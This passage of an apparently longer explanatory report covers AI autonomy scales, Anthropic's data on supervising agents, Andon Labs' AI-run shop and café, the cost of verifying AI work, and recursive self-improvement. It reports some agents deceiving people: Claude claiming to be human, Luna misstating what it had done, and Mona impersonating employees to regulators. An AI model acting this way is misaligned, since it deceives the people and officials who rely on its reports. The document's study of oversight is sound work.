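A manager who reviewed the copies' work would probably notice that mistake before it spread. But reviewing takes time, and several definitions of powerful AI require systems that can work without it. The OpenAI Charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, and Karnofsky's jobs test specifies machines that work "unaided".

Autonomy is how much a system does without people directing, checking or correcting it. It depends on what the system could do unaided and on how much freedom people give it. A thermostat runs for years without help because its job is simple, while a model that could write a whole program may have to wait for its user to approve every command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore treats autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product's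 design. Most of the data come from systems in use, so they reflect people's choices as well as the AI's abilities.

### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define six levels of autonomy alongside their levels of AGI. Each autonomy level describes how a person and an AI divide the work.

| Level | AI's role | What the person does | Example | AI likely to be needed |
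|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1 | Tool | Controls the task and automates minor parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | Calls on the AI for substantial help | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Works with the AI as an equal | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
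| 4 | Expert | Gives guidance and feedback, or does sub-tasks | AI-led scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | No continuous oversight | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Narrow" AI does one kind of task. Emerging AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person at most non-physical tasks, and Exceptional AGI matches the top 1% of skilled adults. The last column is a prediction about when each arrangement will work well. Better AI makes the higher levels possible (the paper's term is "unlocks"), but nobody has to use them. For example, a driving test would still require the candidate to steer even if cars could drive themselves anywhere.

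A Level 5 AI can still talk to people. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI knows when to consult them, and Amodei's definition also allows it to ask for clarification. An AI is a better worker if it asks a question that saves it from spending a week on the wrong project.

In 2025, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale that names the human's role instead. An operator directs the AI, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives advice while the AI leads, an approver signs off risky steps, and an observer watches and can stop the AI. "Consultant" appears in both scales with different meanings. In DeepMind's scale the consultant is an AI with little autonomy, while in the later one it is a human advising an AI that has quite a lot. One person can have several of these roles at once, for example by approving an agent's payments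 but only observing its emails.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that connects the model to its tools, which is cheaper and less risky than running the agent. The code can show that a person has to approve each payment, but not whether that person reads the request before approving it.

### Interventions, interruptions and approvals

Researchers can measure supervision in at least four ways: how often people intervene per task, how long the AI works between interventions, what share of its actions go ahead without review, and how often it succeeds when working without help. The tests in earlier sections mostly measure the last of these, and Anthropic's study measured versions of the other three.

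Its data come from late 2025 and early 2026. One sample contains 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Other samples come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and include 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting them.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it less likely that they intervened less just because they had stopped paying attention.

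Claude's median stretch of work, from starting to stopping for any reason, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then declined somewhat.

People gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had run 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently stopped approving each action and started watching for problems instead. Counting only approvals or only interruptions would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether these users gave Claude more autonomy.

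Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may have been unnecessary.

Among customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share is probably lower, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is about 8,000 actions in this sample.

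Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It partly relies on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, while even the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. This comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes. Time horizons measure how long tasks take humans, and Claude might well finish a task in 42 minutes that takes a person five hours. Better evidence is that the longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust abilities the models already had.

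These habits may not carry over to other work. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. A lawyer may need nearly as much expertise to check an AI's advice as to write it.

### AI-run shops and cafés

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. In 2025, it and Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's office, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes. The store's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month. Anthropic reported that employees had talked the AI into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the AI had claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes seven vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers.

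The company moved on to a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna, which runs mainly on Claude, handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

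Luna recruited its staff successfully but made mistakes with their schedules. It also made mistakes with its orders, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

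The shop has lost money. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The balance fell by an average of $8,000 a month, and at that rate the rest would last less than eight months. Spending may slow now that the shop is set up, but the lease has more than two years left. The reporter also had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, even though a human clerk was standing there.

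It is hard to tell how much Luna decides on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, the AI claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to ask a "Board" when it gets stuck. The SFGate reporter thought people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

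The shop's first dismissal shows how easily people can overestimate an AI's autonomy. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) broke the story in August. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI, Luna, had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, an Andon employee told Luna to review the handbook and later told it about previous warnings. Luna recommended a formal warning, and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. The decision therefore took at least three human interventions, without which the worker would probably have kept the job.

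Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It did much worse at everyday ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context, so a better memory might fix some of this. Other mistakes look more like poor judgement. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's account quoted by Willison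 (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

The café took 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that by May it had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of an original budget of over $21,000, much of which went on one-off setup costs. Some of the early customers probably came out of curiosity. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

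These losses are weak evidence about what AI can do, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too. A fairer test would give several people and several AIs the same budget and similar premises. The individual mistakes are better evidence, since hardly any human manager would order eggs for a café with no way to cook them.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Luna started with the same amount and had lost 40% of it after five months. Morris and colleagues worry that the test could encourage harmful behaviour by making profit the AI's only goal. Evaluators would need to check how the AI made the money as well as how much it made.

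### When checking costs more than doing

An AI that ran a shop well would still save its owner little time if the owner had to review every order. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds a theory of the whole economy on this problem by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. Verification depends on human time and on how long a decision's results take to appear, so its cost falls much more slowly, and supervision becomes the scarce input as the gap widens.

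Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours to write, and checking an AI's version takes two. If the AI works instantly and never makes a mistake, the analyst can finish five reports in the time one used to take. A better AI can't improve on that while the analyst still spends two hours checking each report. Mistakes reduce the speedup, as they did for the experts on GDPval. If the analyst has to redo one report in five, each takes four hours on average, and the speedup falls to 2.5 times. If the AI instead redoes the bad reports until they pass the analyst's check, the average is two and a half hours, and the speedup is four times.

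Suppose the analyst earns $50 an hour and the AI costs $100 per report. With a flawless AI, a finished report costs $200, half of which is for checking. If the AI's price falls to $1, the report costs $101, and 99% of that is for checking. Further cuts to the AI's price would save less than a dollar per report.

The analyst could save more time by checking only one report in four. Human time would then fall twentyfold, to an average of half an hour per report. But if 4% of reports contain a serious error, 40 in every thousand would have one, and about 30 of those would reach clients unchecked.

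Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones according to these two costs:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The paper is most concerned about the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm that uses unchecked AI work there keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. Competition then pushes careful firms to check less too. The paper suggests making firms liable for such harm and investing in better ways to check AI work.

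The number of people who can check AI's work could also shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, so if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer will become expert enough to supervise it. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". A firm might not notice for years, because it would still have its existing experts.

The theory fits the early pattern of adoption. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out, the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But AI companies also had their own reasons to start with programming, so the pattern doesn't show that checking was the main constraint.

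The weakest assumption is that checking will stay expensive. Software can test other software, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof without a mathematician reading it. AI can also review AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews. This is a real problem, since the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did.

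People also don't check everything other people do. A manager rereads a new employee's letters for a few weeks and then stops, because the employee has proved reliable and can be held responsible for mistakes. Experienced Claude Code users seem to make a similar change when they stop approving each action. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause delays without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is being able to intervene. If AI earns that kind of trust, the fivefold limit will no longer apply.

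### Able to work alone, safe to leave alone

Whether it is safe to leave an AI unsupervised depends largely on what happens when it fails, which its success rate doesn't measure. Suppose a drafting AI fails at one task in ten, always by producing an obviously broken document that costs $100 to replace. A payments AI fails at only one task in a thousand, but each time it sends $50,000 to the wrong account. The payments AI fails a hundredth as often, yet its failures cost an average of $50 per task, compared with $10 for the drafting AI.

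An AI can also be unsafe when it succeeds. Mona handled the bureaucracy well enough to get the café a permit, but PYMNTS reports that it also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A more capable AI that did the same would write more convincing emails. A single model could also run thousands of cafés, so its faults could do more harm than those of a bad human manager who runs one.

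Most definitions of powerful AI require only the ability to work alone. For their highest level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues also assume that the AI acts as people intend without constant oversight. Under the other definitions, a company could have powerful AI and still be right to make a person approve every payment.

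## Must the AI be able to improve itself?

AI companies already use AI for some of their own research. This research produces better AI, which might then do the research even better. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for at least three different situations.

In the weakest sense of self-improvement, AI helps human researchers, for example by writing and debugging their code. Almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in this way, so such help alone is weak evidence that powerful AI has arrived.

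In a stronger sense, self-improvement means that AI can do all of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Recursive AI" if it could carry out the whole process of AI research and development without human input, and so create much more advanced systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar condition but adds that the AI must cost no more than the researchers it could replace.

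Other people mean a loop in which each advance in AI makes the next one come sooner, even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

Full automation of research is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress to accelerate. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But fully automated research could still slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI never takes over every research task, but progress can still speed itself up if the share left to people shrinks fast enough and AI also gets cheaper to run.

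### Part of the definition, or a consequence?

People who worry about losing control of AI have a good reason to make self-improvement a criterion. Once AI speeds up its own development, governments and companies may have little time to react, even if AI still can't do most jobs. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

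Amodei instead treats self-improvement as something powerful AI would probably lead to. His definition covers programming, mathematics and engineering, so AI that met it could presumably do AI research. Whether progress then accelerated would also depend on things such as how many chips the company developing it had.

Amodei's approach seems better for a general definition. Requiring powerful AI to cause acceleration might exclude a system that could do every job, just because chips were in short supply, while requiring only that it automate AI research might include a system that could do little else. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, similarly treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research operation, including its people and computers, and holds that self-improvement need not begin at any particular level of AI capability.

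### When does progress speed itself up?

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one measure in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A simple model of progress is:

Rate of progress in A = k × A^f

Here k represents everything that stays fixed, such as the number of researchers, and f measures how strongly past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(f − 1), so each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(f − 1).

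| f | Growth rate after one doubling of A | After ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times the original | 0.25 times | Progress slows |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 1.15 times the original | 4 times | Progress accelerates |

If f is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months. The doublings keep getting shorter, and A becomes infinite in less than eight years. A can't actually become infinite, so f would have to fall at some point, but a lot could change before it did. Progress need not be slow if f is below 1, because a company can keep up a steady pace by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

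Cunningham and colleagues split f into two parts:

f = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, leaving aside any help from AI. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1. The part in brackets is AI's contribution to its own development. Progress accelerates if the two parts add up to more than 1.

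Suppose the direct effect is 0.6, algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up research by 0.6%. The loop through AI then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so f is 0.9 in total and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1% instead, the loop adds 0.5, which raises f to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

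To estimate where AI is now, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this gain is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower.

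The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper assumes that their efficiency triples every year, but it also cites an estimate that it grows tenfold. If only that assumption changed, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Tadepalli also finds that efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the paper's simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

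The return per ECI point is also probably rising. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff now informally estimate a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. If the increase from fourfold to 12-fold took fewer than about seven points, the return over that increase would be above 15% per point. This calculation is only as reliable as the staff's estimates.

### The narrow case

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones affect whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. AI might get rapidly better at programming and mathematics, where it can easily check its answers, but remain poor at editing a podcast or ordering food for a café.

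Self-improvement is a seriously flawed sign of powerful AI, because a laboratory could have a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement and still be far from automating most work. But that gap might not last. A narrow system could discover a better way for models to learn from small amounts of data, which would help with almost everything.

The loop could also stall if AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces what one of them uses to almost nothing. Total efficiency roughly doubles, but the other process then uses nearly all the computing power that training still requires. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at some parts of research than others.

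### Why the share of code written by AI is a weak measure

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but coding is only one part of research. If programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, AI writes all of the code but the researcher works only 1.67 times as fast. The "Automated Coder" milestone in some forecasts has the same limitation, because it requires only that AI can do all of a laboratory's programming.

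The share of code that AI writes also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. An increase from 90% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the share people write from 10% to 1%. AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises its share without replacing any human work.

The amount of finished code is a slightly more useful measure. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The engineers are unlikely to have become eight times as productive, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the increase plausibly means coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as fast.

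Favaro and Clark also compared AI with human researchers at making research decisions, which is closer to the part of the job that coding doesn't cover. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. That is clear progress, though making good individual decisions is easier than running a whole project.

### How much faster is AI research?

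In early 2026, Amodei estimated that AI was making Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster. The best evidence since then comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI was adding roughly 70% to the old pace, compared with Amodei's figure of 15 to 20% earlier in the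 year.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's research was therefore speeding up well before AI could automate all of it.

At least part of the speed-up has another plausible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason before they answer, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which answers succeed. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same one-off jump, a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that the earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

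METR's own results partly fit this explanation. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes every developer's models, as it might if Anthropic had been catching up. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the current acceleration, and most of the evidence for it is secret. The next year or two should help settle the matter, because a self-sustaining loop would keep increasing the pace of progress, while a one-off jump would leave it at a new, steady level.

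Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual researchers are much higher than estimates for overall progress, but the two can be consistent. Cotra starts from "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older algorithms. If better algorithms normally provide 60% of the growth in effective compute and more computing power provides 40%, doubling that growth rate without buying chips any faster requires algorithms to improve 2.7 times as fast.

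Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Labour would then have to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or about sevenfold in this example. After several months of fast progress, the easiest discoveries are gone, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold.

| Estimate | Date | What gets faster | Basis |
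|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20% | Early 2026 | Anthropic's overall work | Amodei's judgement |
| About 4 times | April 2026 | Anthropic staff | Staff survey |
| 1.9 times | November 2026 | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores | METR's analysis |
| About 12 times | November 2026 | Anthropic staff | Informal staff reports |

The staff estimates are the weakest of these. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

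A threshold can be awkward to apply even with good data. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. By November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

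### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes what used to be a year's progress in less than two months.

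This doesn't mean that AI has made OpenAI's researchers seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited all at once from two years of saved-up human research and unused computing capacity. OpenAI's president had described the model released around the time of the change as the product of two years of research. In gw's view, this ordinary explanation should be the default. It could account for a sudden drop, but it becomes less convincing the longer the fast progress continues.

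Loss can also fail to reflect real progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore have a strong feedback loop in reinforcement learning that doesn't show up in its loss.

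### What could stop the loop?

AI can suggest thousands of experiments, but running them takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside the final training runs used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making researchers 100 times as fast with the same chips would speed up discoveries only tenfold. New algorithms may also need bigger computers to be worthwhile. One study found that new algorithms improved pretraining efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

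There are several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, AI might choose experiments better, and more capable AI brings in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have looked for different methods. Nobody has good evidence on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

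A better algorithm can't help develop its successor until a company has built it into a model that its researchers use. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast gains can compound. If each model's gain leads to one twice as large in the next model, and a new model takes six months to develop, gains can at most double every six months, however many AI researchers are at work. Shorter development cycles would raise the limit, but gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months each.

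One objection is that returns may diminish, because some improvements are possible only once, such as Tadepalli's example of removing duplicated text from training data. The main reply is that the model allows for this, since f can exceed 1 even if ideas get harder to find, as long as AI's help grows fast enough. A scientific breakthrough could also make new easy improvements possible. The loop might still stop after a while, but even a temporary loop could produce a very large jump.

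AI progress may depend more on data, and less on algorithms, than it seems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. AI that is good at designing models might therefore contribute less than people expect. But AI can also filter data and create practice problems for reinforcement learning, so the importance of data may change what AI has to automate without preventing it from improving itself.

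Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. METR's judgement is probably the best informed available, although Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the published version.

### Can anyone outside a laboratory tell?

Outsiders can measure how fast released models improve, but this understates progress inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The sustained acceleration became clear only with data on unreleased models.

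Burtsev shows that fast progress doesn't prove there is a self-sustaining loop, and slow progress doesn't rule one out, because a company can advance quickly by buying more chips, and a new loop can be too weak at first to notice. Improvements that spread between companies could even create a loop across the industry when no single company has one, so an investigation of one laboratory could miss it.

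To detect a loop, evaluators would need to know how fast algorithms are improving and how much a company spends on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. They would also need to know how much a more capable model speeds up research, ideally from an experiment that gives different teams different models. Companies have most of this information but are reluctant to share it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

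Giving evaluators access to a laboratory doesn't let the public check all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the cause of the acceleration, although METR was able to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

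Whether AI can do research on its own is easier to test. An evaluator could give an AI and a human team the same computing budget and see which trains the better model. Organisations outside the leading laboratories can already do this with small models, and METR has studied human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. But a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and few of these organisations have enough chips to run the test on large models.

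## Do the criteria agree when applied to the same system?

The criteria give conflicting answers about GPT-6 Astra, the model whose release in September 2026 prompted Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang to say that AGI had arrived. Astra solves research-level mathematics problems and can learn unfamiliar games, usually taking fewer moves to do so than people need, but it fails about four fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Whether it counts as AGI depends on which of these results a definition includes and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

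### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he had also agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

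Before Astra came out, Brockman had been a little more specific. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a podcast summary, quotes him predicting AGI that would be "still going to be jagged" but would have a floor, so that AI could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra doesn't clearly reach that floor. According to OpenAI figures listed by AGI Society, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of those tasks may be hard for people too, but the scores suggest Astra still can't reliably do a lot of ordinary computer work.

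According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he didn't mention that benchmark in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until an agent, or one person using a model, does it.

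Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but had also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

### Which tests has Astra taken?

AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, none of which the field generally accepts. The strongest evidence in Astra's favour is its result on ARC-AGI-3, where it beat the typical person at learning new games. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are much simpler than the real world.

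For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Some of the proposed tests don't suit a language model. The Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra would need a robot to attempt it, and might fail because of the robot. Nilsson's employment test is more relevant. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found in November that even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

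Other models' work is also easily mistaken for Astra's. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily Astra's own.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

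Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

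As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If it can't, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to one of Brundage's. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
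3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms.
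9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries on the same terms.
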